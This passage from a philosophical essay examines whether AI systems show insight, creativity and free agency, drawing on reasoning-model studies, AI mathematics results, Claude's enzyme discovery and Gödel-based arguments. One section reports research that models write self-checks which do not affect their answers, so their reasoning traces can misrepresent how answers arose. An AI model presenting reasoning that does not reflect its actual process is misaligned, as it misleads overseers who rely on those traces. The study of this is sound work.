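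These findings don't show that changing strategy causes mistakes, since a model may write "wait" because its attempt is already going badly, which is also when people look for a new approach. The figures for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to the model that started the discussion, are the least reliable because the paper reports that it changes strategy 5% of the time in one place and at most 0.25% in another.

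Telling a model to reconsider worked better than leaving it to do so unprompted. After each first answer, the researchers asked again, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as the second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Accuracy on crosswords rose by less than half a percentage point, and on Rush Hour hardly at all. The gains were larger where the model had been most uncertain, as measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next words. Some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt, but the models evidently had some ability to do better that they did not use at the right moments. A doctor who thought of the recovery room only when a nurse told her to think again would be in a similar position.

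The three-part definition also differs from what psychologists mean by insight. A person can have an insight about a problem that she could have solved last year by other means, and she can have a false insight, which the third condition rules out. So "ahas" are rare in the study partly because of how it defines them. The detector also depends on wording, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge, and a model could come to represent a problem differently without writing "wait", just as Poincaré went on with his conversation after his insight.

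The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, making them roughly two years older than GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that produced some of the mathematics described below. Those the researchers trained have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The study is good evidence that writing "wait" is not a reliable sign of insight in small models, but weak evidence about the strongest ones.

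### Reasoning that does not affect the answer

If a model's written reasoning were a faithful record of how it reached an answer, one could look for insight by reading it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this one step at a time. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the model needed the step, and once with the earlier steps corrupted too, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without their support. A step's score is the average of the two effects:

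score = ½ (|*N*| + |*S*|)

Here *N* is the change in confidence when the earlier steps are intact, and *S* is the change when they are corrupted. Zhao and colleagues treat a step that scores 0.005 or less as decorative, because the answer barely depends on it.

On a standard set of maths problems, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the earlier figures but left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. In another, a model followed its check and recovered. The researchers could also push a model towards using or ignoring a step by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and so get it to use a step it would otherwise have ignored.

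The method works by changing numbers, so it suits arithmetic better than other kinds of reasoning. It still undermines the idea that one can detect insight by reading a model's reasoning trace. A model can write a convincing account of checking its work when the check did not affect the result, much as Maier's volunteers were wrong about what had given them their idea. The trace may also omit whatever did produce the answer.

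These models are considerably newer than the ones d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained, since a revision of the paper added systems as recent as Kimi-K2.6. They are probably months behind the frontier instead of years. But they are all openly available, and none of them produced the results that have attracted the most attention.

### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

A proof is easier to assess than a trace, because its validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It can be harder to establish whether a proof is new. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that "open" there only meant he did not know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*,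 GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

Bloom has since helped to build a better test. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe 68 problems that he picked from 652 still open in August 2026, choosing the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting. He required that a solution, if a person had found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The research organisation Epoch AI runs each model on the same problems with the same budget. Its system is a recent example of *generate and test*, in which one process proposes solutions and another checks them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) sets out how it works:

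1. The organisers start from a statement of each problem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. They took 50 of the 68 statements from an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains and produced the others themselves.
2. The model receives the statement inside a sealed computing environment with no internet access. It has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, none later than 2022.
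3. It tries out ideas, runs code, keeps notes, hands parts of the work to subordinate agents, and writes a proof or a disproof.
4. A separate program called Comparator checks whether the submission establishes exactly the original statement and uses only permitted axioms.
5. If the check fails, the model can try again until it succeeds, spends $300, or has worked for 72 hours.

Five AI systems took the test in the first round. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems out of 68.

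This system has Valéry's two parts, an inventor and a judge. The model is a far better inventor than the afternoon program because it can use an error message to revise its next attempt. The checker tests only whether a proof is valid. It would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as the solution to a famous problem, if someone had entered that as the question. Bloom judged which questions were worth answering.

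The figure of two in 68 includes the failures, which company announcements tend to leave out. The two successes are also unusually clean evidence of creative output. Nobody had a solution in August 2026, so the model could not have memorised one. Lean confirmed the proofs, and a leading specialist had judged beforehand that an answer would matter. By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68, and many of those solutions came in a single release from OpenAI.

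### The October manuscripts

That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts by a model that OpenAI had neither named nor made public. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI has said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can run the model and get the same results. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine must also be able to repeat its process, and outsiders cannot yet check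 whether this model can.

One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to find approximate solutions even slightly better than those a standard method gives. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first impressions of his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her. She found the paper almost impossible to read without help from an AI. But she could see that the proof depends on a bizarre new "code", a way of encoding information, which is built recursively and is unlike the codes specialists had been using. She called it "some alien craziness". The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson thought that no human had yet understood it, or almost any of the others.

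This may be the best candidate so far for Boden's transformational creativity in a machine. It is too early to be confident, because only someone who understands the new code can tell whether it breaks the rules of the field or just explores a new area within them. Moshkovitz suspects that a proof using a more natural code may exist. An earlier result fits the combinatorial kind more clearly. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and says that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

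Verification has been slow and has turned up mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A company representative said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification (Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the remark from Retraction Watch).

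A Lean certificate does not remove every doubt either. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a certificate. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) explains. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but not the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two. On 26 October the company announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to understand the universe, is mathematically sound. It is withholding that 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct.

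The evidence for creative output varies by manuscript. It is strong where Lean has checked the right statement and the problem was really open, and weak elsewhere. There is much less evidence about insight. OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups, and the work of Zhao and colleagues gives reason to doubt that even a full transcript would show how the ideas arose.

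### The enzyme that Claude may have heard about

The process behind Anthropic's contested discovery of September 2026 is better documented. Its scientists asked Claude, the company's language model, to search a huge genetic database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that they gathered more than 200,000 possible enzymes, picked out some 3,500 candidate systems, and narrowed these to about twenty. While examining one of them, an agent looked at the DNA beside the gene and noticed a sequence that repeated at regular intervals. Laboratory tests later confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules, whose function is still unknown.

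An ordinary search program sorts sequences by features that somebody chose in advance, so it misses oddities outside them. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, say that Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and they attribute this to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA. If they are right, something in the model picked out an unexpected feature and changed what it did next. That is closer to insight than writing "wait", because it connects the noticing to a mechanism, but it doesn't show that the model understood why the repeats mattered. By the Lovelace test, the explanation counts against Claude because its designers can now say how it found the repeats, though it seems that the explanation should count in Claude's favour.

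More seriously, the discovery may not have been Claude's at all. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing their findings. While using Claude for his work, he had shared a draft manuscript, his dissertation and other details with it. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. Mestre accepts that the overlap could be a coincidence, and says nobody can be sure without looking more closely at what the agents did.

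The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge have made a similar accusation about the Navier–Stokes solution, and OpenAI denies it (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)). Experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

These disputes matter philosophically because Kronfeldner makes *originality* a condition of creativity. For her, Newton's calculus was creative because he did not copy it from Leibniz. If Claude had no access to Mestre's work, its finding could be original even though a group in Copenhagen reached it earlier. If his draft was in the training data, an identical report would be closer to recall. Telling the two cases apart would require examining the training data, which the company controls, because the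 output would be the same in both.

### Whether creativity needs an agent

If specialists come to understand the Unique Games proof and find the strange code useful, the code will be new and valuable, and therefore creative by the standard definition in psychology. Under the agency condition, it will be creative only if it also came from an agent's own activity.

The condition has support beyond the snowflake example. Dustin Stokes points out that "creative" is a term of praise, and argues that people do not rightly praise what happens by accident. Someone who believes that God designed the sunset may call it creative, and may stop doing so on losing that belief, although the sunset looks the same. Some philosophers go further and drop value from the definition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird think that a torture device that fails even as a torture device can be creative, as long as it is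 new and its maker produced it in the right way. On their view, the usefulness of the Unique Games proof would not help to settle whether it was creative.

On the other hand, mathematicians seem able to tell that a proof is inventive before they know who wrote it. If the Unique Games proof had been unsigned, its readers would have called the code creative, and it seems odd that they should have to take this back on learning that a machine wrote it. A defender of the condition can answer that a caver who found McKinlay's limestone *David* would also admire the sculptor, and would take that back on learning that rainwater had formed it. But a system that proposes a proof, finds the gap and repairs it is correcting its work, as a sculptor does when discarding a badly made arm and starting again. Rainwater does not do this, so the comparison with natural accidents is weaker than it looks.

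If creativity does need an agent, we have to identify the agent in this case. OpenAI's staff built the model and posed the problem, but crediting them with the code would be like crediting Newton's schoolmaster with calculus, which is the point of Turing's remark about teaching. The model itself might qualify under List's three conditions, since it pursues a goal, has different approaches open to it, and may select among them because of that goal. No one has yet run the tests that would show whether its goals control what it does. If there was no agent, a machine has answered a central question in computer science without anyone being creative. That position is consistent, but the agency condition would then affect only whether we should call a machine's discoveries creative, without limiting what machines can discover.

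For the question of free choice, whether a machine shows agency matters more than whether its work is called creative, and there is little evidence of agency so far. People chose what to work on in every case. Bloom selected the 68 problems, OpenAI posed the 4,000, and Anthropic's scientists asked for reverse transcriptases. Voyager picks its own tasks, but only inside a game, and its designers told it to explore. The staff gave the bed system its question. It would be better evidence of creative agency if the system asked, unprompted and with no patients waiting, why the hospital closes the recovery room at six.

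## Whether insight can be computed

A sceptic can accept everything that OpenAI's mathematical model has produced and still hold that no program can have human insight. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that insight needs more than following rules, and several writers have tried to prove it. The best-known attempt uses a theorem about arithmetic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### A sentence the system cannot prove

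A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them, all precise enough for a machine to check each step. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel found a way to code sentences as numbers, so that a sentence of arithmetic can describe what a formal system proves. For any formal system F that can do simple arithmetic, he could write a sentence, G(F), that in effect means "F does not prove this sentence". Suppose F is consistent.

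1. If F proved G(F), it could check its own proof, and so it would also prove that it had proved G(F). But G(F) says that it has not, so F would contradict itself.
2. F is consistent, so it does not prove G(F).
3. That is what G(F) says, so G(F) is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this to the mind. A machine has a limited number of types of operation, which we could write down as axioms and rules, so whatever it can produce as true corresponds to a theorem of some formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a true sentence it cannot produce as true. But a person who follows the three steps can see the sentence is true, so Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. If he is right, the influential theory that the human mind is a computer is false, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose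 Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine would have a new Gödel sentence. Lucas says this is true even of a machine with a routine that adds such sentences forever. Turing had objected that a person can triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas replies that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to specify a single machine that does everything a mind does, and that whichever one they specify will fail.

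Lucas's argument is about what a machine can do, whether or not it feels anything, so *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classes it with the objections about which outputs a computer can produce from given inputs. Lucas allows that engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour. He denies only that one machine could simulate every piece. So even if he is right, a machine could still think of the recovery room.

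### Whether we can see that the system is consistent

The three steps assume that F is consistent, so they establish only that *if* F is consistent, G(F) is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F can prove this conditional too. By Gödel's second theorem, however, F cannot prove its own consistency. A person therefore has an advantage over F only if she knows that F is consistent.

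Mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But a system F that captured all of a person's reasoning might be as complex as her brain. If the doctor had a printout of F, running to millions of pages, she could not tell whether it contained a contradiction. She would still know that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, but F could prove that too.

Lucas saw this difficulty. He concedes that nobody can give an absolute proof of consistency, but argues that people's contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine. People drop contradictions they notice, whereas an inconsistent formal system would prove every sentence. He thinks it is reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency, since thinking would be impossible otherwise.

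But someone determined to remove contradictions may still miss some. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply rooted in ordinary ways of thinking and still turned out to be inconsistent. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), a core objection to the argument is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Even if the doctor were certain her reasoning was sound, she could conclude nothing from that about the system in the printout unless she also knew that the system described her reasoning.

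Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) explains that he left two possibilities open: either no idealised machine has the same mathematical output as an idealised human mind, or there are mathematical truths that even that mind cannot prove. Lucas claims to have established the first. Someone who thinks the mind is a machine can accept the second, since it would not be very surprising if there were truths about numbers that nobody could ever prove.

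### Penrose's new argument

The mathematician Roger Penrose defends a more careful version of the argument in his book *Shadows of the Mind*. He first argues that mathematicians do not rely on an algorithm they could know to be sound. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Chalmers agrees, but says mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know it is sound.

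Penrose finds this implausible. He argues that if the algorithm consisted of axioms and rules we rely on, we should be able to see that each is correct. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a whole brain would not look like a list of axioms. It would process a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". Penrose also doubts that evolution would have produced an algorithm good enough for advanced mathematics, which was of no use to our ancestors. He thinks it more likely that evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding. Even if he is right, that capacity could still be computational.

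His second argument avoids the question of whether anyone could recognise F as sound by examining it. In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) imagines an idealised mathematician who reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof that people could in principle use, or "I am F" for short.
2. Those methods are sound, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F", must then be sound too.
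3. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that G(F′) is true by assuming "I am F", and F′ ought to be able to prove anything I can work out from that assumption.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers considers this much better than earlier versions, but he thinks that step 2 is at fault because it assumes that we know we are sound. He supports this with an argument that Daryl McCullough suggested to him. Imagine a reasoner that is certain of its own consistency. Write B(H) for "I believe H", and let H be a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe it:

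H ↔ ¬B(H)

If the reasoner believed H, it would notice this and so believe B(H). It would also believe ¬B(H), which follows from H, so it would believe a contradiction. But it is certain that it never believes contradictions, so it concludes that it does not believe H. By its own reasoning, H is then true, so it now believes H and has contradicted itself.

This contradiction doesn't depend on the reasoner being a computer, so it would also arise for an immaterial soul. Penrose blames the contradiction in his own argument on the assumption that he is F. Chalmers concludes that the mistake is assuming that Penrose *knows* he is sound. We may well be sound, but we cannot know it with the certainty that the argument requires.

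Penrose answers that Chalmers gets a contradiction only by letting the reasoner make assertions about anything. Penrose considers only *P-sentences*, which are statements that a certain computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a P-sentence because it is equivalent to the statement that a program searching for an exception would run for ever. Penrose imagines a being that asserts all the true P-sentences and nothing else. Such a being is not a computer. It could trust its own assertions without contradiction because H is not a P-sentence for it, so it never has to assert H.

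This shows that a non-computational reasoner *could* know that it was sound about P-sentences, but not that people have such knowledge. If we are F, then H is a P-sentence after all, because "F never proves H" means that a certain computation never stops, and being certain of our own soundness would lead to a contradiction as before. So someone who thinks the mind is a machine can say that mathematicians rely on their methods without being certain that those methods are sound. Penrose objects that the whole point of a proof is to instil belief, and that doubting mathematical reasoning as such would undermine science. But a person can reasonably believe a proof, and rely on it to build a bridge, without being certain that every method of proof people could ever use is sound.

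Logicians have found other problems with Penrose's new argument. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that it requires notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences containing those same notions. Such sentences easily lead to paradox, as "this sentence is false" does. He constructs a formal system with both notions in which Gödel's either/or conclusion is provable. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of Penrose's argument. An indirect version works in one theory, but only because of what the paper calls a pathological feature.

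According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by Lucas or Penrose but disagree about where they go wrong. Penrose complains that critics assume there must be a flaw and then go looking for it. The complaint is fair, but his argument still depends on the premise that we know our reasoning is sound, which he has not shown.

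### Uses that nobody can list

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a different argument, based on biology, in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start from *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that an organism's surroundings present to it. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. These uses have no definite number or natural order, and nobody can deduce one use from another. So, they argue, no procedure can list them all in advance. An algorithm has to work within the categories it starts with, whereas organisms constantly discover uses outside any such categories. They conclude that an AGI is impossible if it has to be an algorithm.

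The recovery room seems to be a good example. It is officially for patients waking up after day surgery. A program whose database contained only ward beds could move patients between them for a year without proposing the recovery room.

However, one can find a new use without listing every possible use. The doctor has no such list either. In a sense, the list is even easy to make. A program could print every string of letters in order of length, and it would eventually print a description of any use that anybody could put into words. Nearly all the output would be gibberish, and the difficulty would be to recognise the few good suggestions. So the argument depends less on the fact that nobody can list the uses in advance than on the claim that an algorithm cannot go beyond its initial categories.

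That claim is true of the ward-bed program but doubtful for systems that learn. In 2019 OpenAI trained simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The researchers rewarded them for hiding or for finding the hiders, and did not tell them what the objects were for. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. Later the seekers found they could climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to a shelter. The researchers had not known this was possible and had not given the agents a category for boxes that can be ridden.

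Language models learn their categories too. Nobody programmed the "space neurons" that Gurnee and Tegmark found. If Anthropic's account is correct, Claude identified the repeats beside an enzyme gene although nobody had listed them as a feature to look for. Such a model, given the hospital's floor plans, could connect "monitored, staffed and empty after six" with "somewhere to sleep".

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that these systems still have fixed limits. The hide-and-seek agents could only move, grab and lock things, and a language model has a fixed vocabulary of word fragments. But people also have fixed limits, such as the types of receptor in their eyes and the muscles in their hands, and they can write about new things with the same 26 letters. A better reply is that most language models stop adjusting their parameters after training, while animals keep learning until they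 die. These models can keep a new category only by writing it down, as Voyager does with its library of programs. This difference is real, but it comes from how people currently run the models and does not follow from their being algorithms.

The argument is strongest on goals. Opening a tin with a screwdriver is useful only to someone who wants the tin open. The researchers chose what counted as winning at hide-and-seek, and hospital staff decided that the bed system should find beds. An organism has its own goals because it has to keep itself alive.

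### Whether a free agent has to maintain itself

The biologist Kevin Farnsworth makes self-maintenance a condition of free will. In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017), he argues that an agent can determine what it does only if it has a self to do the determining. He thinks only a *Kantian whole* has such a self, meaning a system whose parts exist by means of one another and for the sake of the whole. A bacterium's membrane, for example, holds in the chemicals that rebuild it.

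Farnsworth requires more for free will than being a Kantian whole, since even a tree might be one. The agent must also have more than one possible course of action, and a way of choosing between them that isn't random. It must use a model of itself to predict where each option would lead, and evaluate the options by a goal it generates itself. He does not think consciousness is necessary, and he believes fairly simple organisms may qualify if they can learn. List quotes his view that the "main impediment" for present-day robots is "their lack of being a Kantian whole".

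The bed system does not meet this condition. Technicians replace its failed disks, the hospital pays for its electricity, and nothing it does for patients keeps its own parts working. But Farnsworth's objection applies only to present robots, not to every possible machine. A robot that made its own spare parts, found its own energy, and rebuilt the equipment that did these things would be a Kantian whole. If it also met his other conditions, he would have to accept that it had free will, even if every process inside it was computable.

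Self-maintenance may not matter so much to freedom. A patient whose heart and lungs have failed may depend entirely on a machine and its operators to stay alive, yet she can still freely refuse further treatment. Farnsworth could point out that most of the patient's cells still maintain themselves. But if surgeons gradually replaced those too with parts that needed regular servicing, and she went on thinking and deciding as before, it would be strange to say that she lost her free will once she depended more on servicing than on self-repair.

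Self-maintenance may instead help explain where an agent's goals come from. A system that has to keep itself going has something at stake, whereas the bed system will be unaffected if A dies. But goals that come from self-maintenance may not be moral. If the rebuilt robot judged every option by whether it helped the robot survive, it would give B the bed only when that helped the robot survive. People can put a stranger's life before their own, and an account of free *moral* choice has to allow for this.

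### Deutsch's universality argument

By contrast, the physicist David Deutsch argues in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks* that the laws of physics imply that an AGI must be possible. He relies on the *universality of computation*, the principle that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process as accurately as we like. In 1985 he reformulated this as a principle of physics, in terms of quantum computers. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does. If the doctor's brain can come up with the recovery room, a sufficiently detailed simulation of that brain could too, given the same information.

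This challenges Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's position. If an organism can find a new use for a screwdriver, and a computer can simulate the organism and its surroundings, then a computation can find that use. To reject this conclusion, they would have to deny either that such a simulation is possible in principle or that what it did would count as finding anything.

Penrose rejects the principle itself, because he believes that some physical processes are not computable. He suggests that they occur when quantum states collapse in microtubules, tiny tubes inside brain cells. He admits that it would be extraordinarily hard to explain how the brain could maintain the delicate quantum states this requires, and that the physical theory does not yet exist. His main evidence that such processes occur is the argument from Gödel, so if that argument fails, there is much less reason to reject the principle.

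Deutsch thinks that nobody yet knows how to program creativity, by which he means the ability to conjecture new explanations and criticise them, and that we will not be able to until philosophers understand how it works. He compares the hope that it will appear in large enough computers to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough. Calì makes a similar point about freedom in *Free will and algorithms*. A leading AI researcher told him, "Tell me what something looks like and I will reproduce it for you", and Calì replies that we do not know what we would have to reproduce. He infers that ambitious free will, if it exists, can never be reproduced. Deutsch's inference that we have more to learn seems safer, because parents have always produced new people with whatever freedom people have, without knowing what freedom is.

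Recent systems have not led Deutsch to abandon this position, though he has said what would change his mind about one of them. At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether he would be convinced by a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch said he thought he would. The October 2026 mathematics results do not clearly meet this standard, because OpenAI chose the problems and has shown little of how the model solved them. The results do give some reason to doubt his view that people must understand creativity before they can program it, because researchers trained the model without a theory of creativity.

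Universality implies that a suitable program exists if physics is computable, but not that anyone will find it or that it would run fast enough to be useful. It also does not settle whether a program that did everything the doctor does would be free.

### Copying and prediction

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests a physical difference that might matter here. He proposes that freedom may require a kind of unpredictability that no technology could remove. He means *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, where nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes. Ordinary randomness is not enough. Physicists cannot say when a radioactive atom will decay, for example, but they can calculate the probability that it will do so in the next hour.

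The most obvious way to predict what a person will do is to copy her and watch the copy. Quantum mechanics limits this, because no process can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state (the *no-cloning theorem*). If the doctor's decisions sometimes depend on tiny quantum details in her brain, and nobody can trace these back to anything measurable, then nobody could copy her accurately enough to predict even the probabilities of her choices. Aaronson speculates that some such details might go back to the state of the universe at the Big Bang. He presents the whole idea as a possibility for science to investigate, since neuroscientists might one day find that a copy without the quantum details predicts people perfectly well.

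By contrast, a technician can predict what ordinary software like the bed system will propose by running a copy on another computer with the same parameters, inputs and random seed. If the system draws its random numbers from a radioactive source, the technician can still calculate how likely each proposal is. By Aaronson's standard, the system is not free in either case.

This limitation is not permanent either. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has described "mortal computation", in which a network learns to use the quirks of one particular piece of hardware, so what it has learned is lost when that hardware fails. Such a network would be much harder to copy than ordinary software. To meet Aaronson's standard, it would also have to depend on the right sort of quantum details, but his proposal doesn't limit this to living cells.

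Being copyable probably does not take away an agent's control either. Suppose scientists secretly copied the doctor last night and have just watched the copy think of the recovery room. The doctor then has the same idea and rings the nurse, for the same reasons she would have had if no copy existed. This fits List's view that a predictable choice can still be free. Aaronson can reply that a perfect copy may be physically impossible. But if it were possible, most people would probably want to know what the doctor did and why before deciding that she had never been free.

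The hospital manager who rigged the bed system's seed relied on having a copy to experiment on. An agent that nobody can copy is safer from this kind of manipulation, but that doesn't make its decisions any better.

### Control is a separate question

Even if one of these arguments against machines succeeded and human insight turned out not to be algorithmic, it would not follow that people control their insights. If a Geiger counter beside a radioactive source kept clicking forever, almost certainly no program could generate the pattern of clicks, yet no one thinks the counter is free.

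The defenders of these arguments partly acknowledge this. Lucas claims only that the argument from mechanism against human freedom has lost its power, and says that many other arguments against it remain. Penrose says he isn't sure what he thinks about free will, and points out that a non-computable theory might still determine every choice mathematically. The doctor's decision would then be fixed in advance even though no computer could work it out, and a libertarian would still object.

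Lucas allows that engineers might build a system so complex that it began to have "a mind of its own". He would not call it a machine, because it would no longer work on mechanical principles, but it would still be artificial. His argument therefore does not rule out every kind of artificial general intelligence. Whether such a system would choose freely is a separate question.

Calì sees that breaking a pattern does not amount to freedom. He imagines instructing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, to make one random move after every twelve good ones. Neither the random move nor the other twelve would be free, he says. He then asks whether a computer could lose deliberately, as a champion might to let a promising young player win. This is a better test because it concerns the reason for the move. A program that gave weight to the young player's confidence could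 choose a losing move for that reason, and would choose differently against a rival grandmaster. Such a program could be entirely algorithmic and still have more control over its move than the Geiger counter has over its clicks.

The same is true of the hospital. Suppose engineers connected the bed system to a device that could determine whether any given computation would ever stop. No ordinary computer can do this for every computation, so no algorithm could do everything the combined system could. If the system's only aim was still to fill beds, it would send A home whenever that improved its score.

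## Insight in moral decisions

Moral insight includes both seeing a situation rightly and devising a better option. Suppose patient A lives alone and is terrified of falling on the stairs. A nurse who notices this sees the decision differently, even if the nurse can't think of anything new to do. The doctor who thinks of using the recovery room has found a new option. Even a device that could settle any computation would not help patient A if the bed system's score left out what matters about her. A machine might manage one kind of insight without the other.

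### The mother-in-law who looked again

The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch gave the best-known example of coming to see a situation rightly. A mother-in-law, M, thinks her son has married beneath him and finds her daughter-in-law, D, "pert and familiar" and tiresomely juvenile. M then reflects that she herself is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple and delightfully youthful. M behaves impeccably towards D throughout, and Murdoch suggested imagining that D has emigrated or died, so that the whole change happens in M's mind.

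Gallego-Ortiz (2026), in *Iris Murdoch’s Concept of Imagination and Its Role in Moral Life*, argues that M makes moral progress by understanding differently, not by choosing differently. Murdoch still thought that such changes affect freedom. "I can only choose within the world I can see," she wrote. While M sees only a rude girl, she may never think to confide in D or ask her advice. For Murdoch, the enemy of freedom is *fantasy*, the self-serving images that hide what other people are like. The remedy is *attention*, a patient, just and loving way of looking at an individual. Gallego-Ortiz contrasts this with the philosopher John McDowell's view that moral perception is sensitivity to reasons for acting. M is trying to understand D, not to work out what to do about her.

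M also has more control over her insight than Poincaré had over his. She decides to look again and knows which of her own faults to correct for, though she cannot decide what she will see. She might still be fooling herself, since a generous picture of someone can be as false as a jealous one. Murdoch answers that every picture of a person is imperfect and that M has to keep revising hers.

A test that recorded only how M treats D would detect no change. An examiner could learn more by asking about other situations, such as what M would say if her son talked of leaving D. Her new view would probably affect her response, so the example is an objection to judging people by their actual conduct, but less clearly an objection to judging them by everything they would do.

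The opposite mistake is easier to make with a language model. If asked to redescribe D more kindly, it will do so at once, even though it had no earlier view to give up. Likewise, the bed system might print "patient A is afraid of falling" and then discharge her exactly as before. The system would give better evidence of a changed view if A's fear also affected when it sent her home and whether it first asked if anyone could stay with her.

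### Thinking of something better to do

Philosophers usually discuss how people devise new options as part of *moral imagination*. In his 1993 book *Moral Imagination*, Mark Johnson argued that people seldom reason morally by applying a precise rule to a case. Concepts such as "lie" have clear central cases and unclear borderline ones, and people extend these concepts by metaphor and comparison. For Johnson, moral imagination includes seeing what one could do in a situation and picturing the help and harm that would probably follow.

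Ratajczyk's (2023) doctoral thesis at the University of Antwerp, *Moral Creativity*, focuses on cases in which people try to improve a particular situation morally in an innovative way. In two of these cases, people took an option that nobody had offered them. During the Christmas truce of the First World War, soldiers made a moment of peace by fraternising with the enemy. Scheherazade marries a king who kills each new wife in the morning, and she stays alive by leaving every night's story unfinished.

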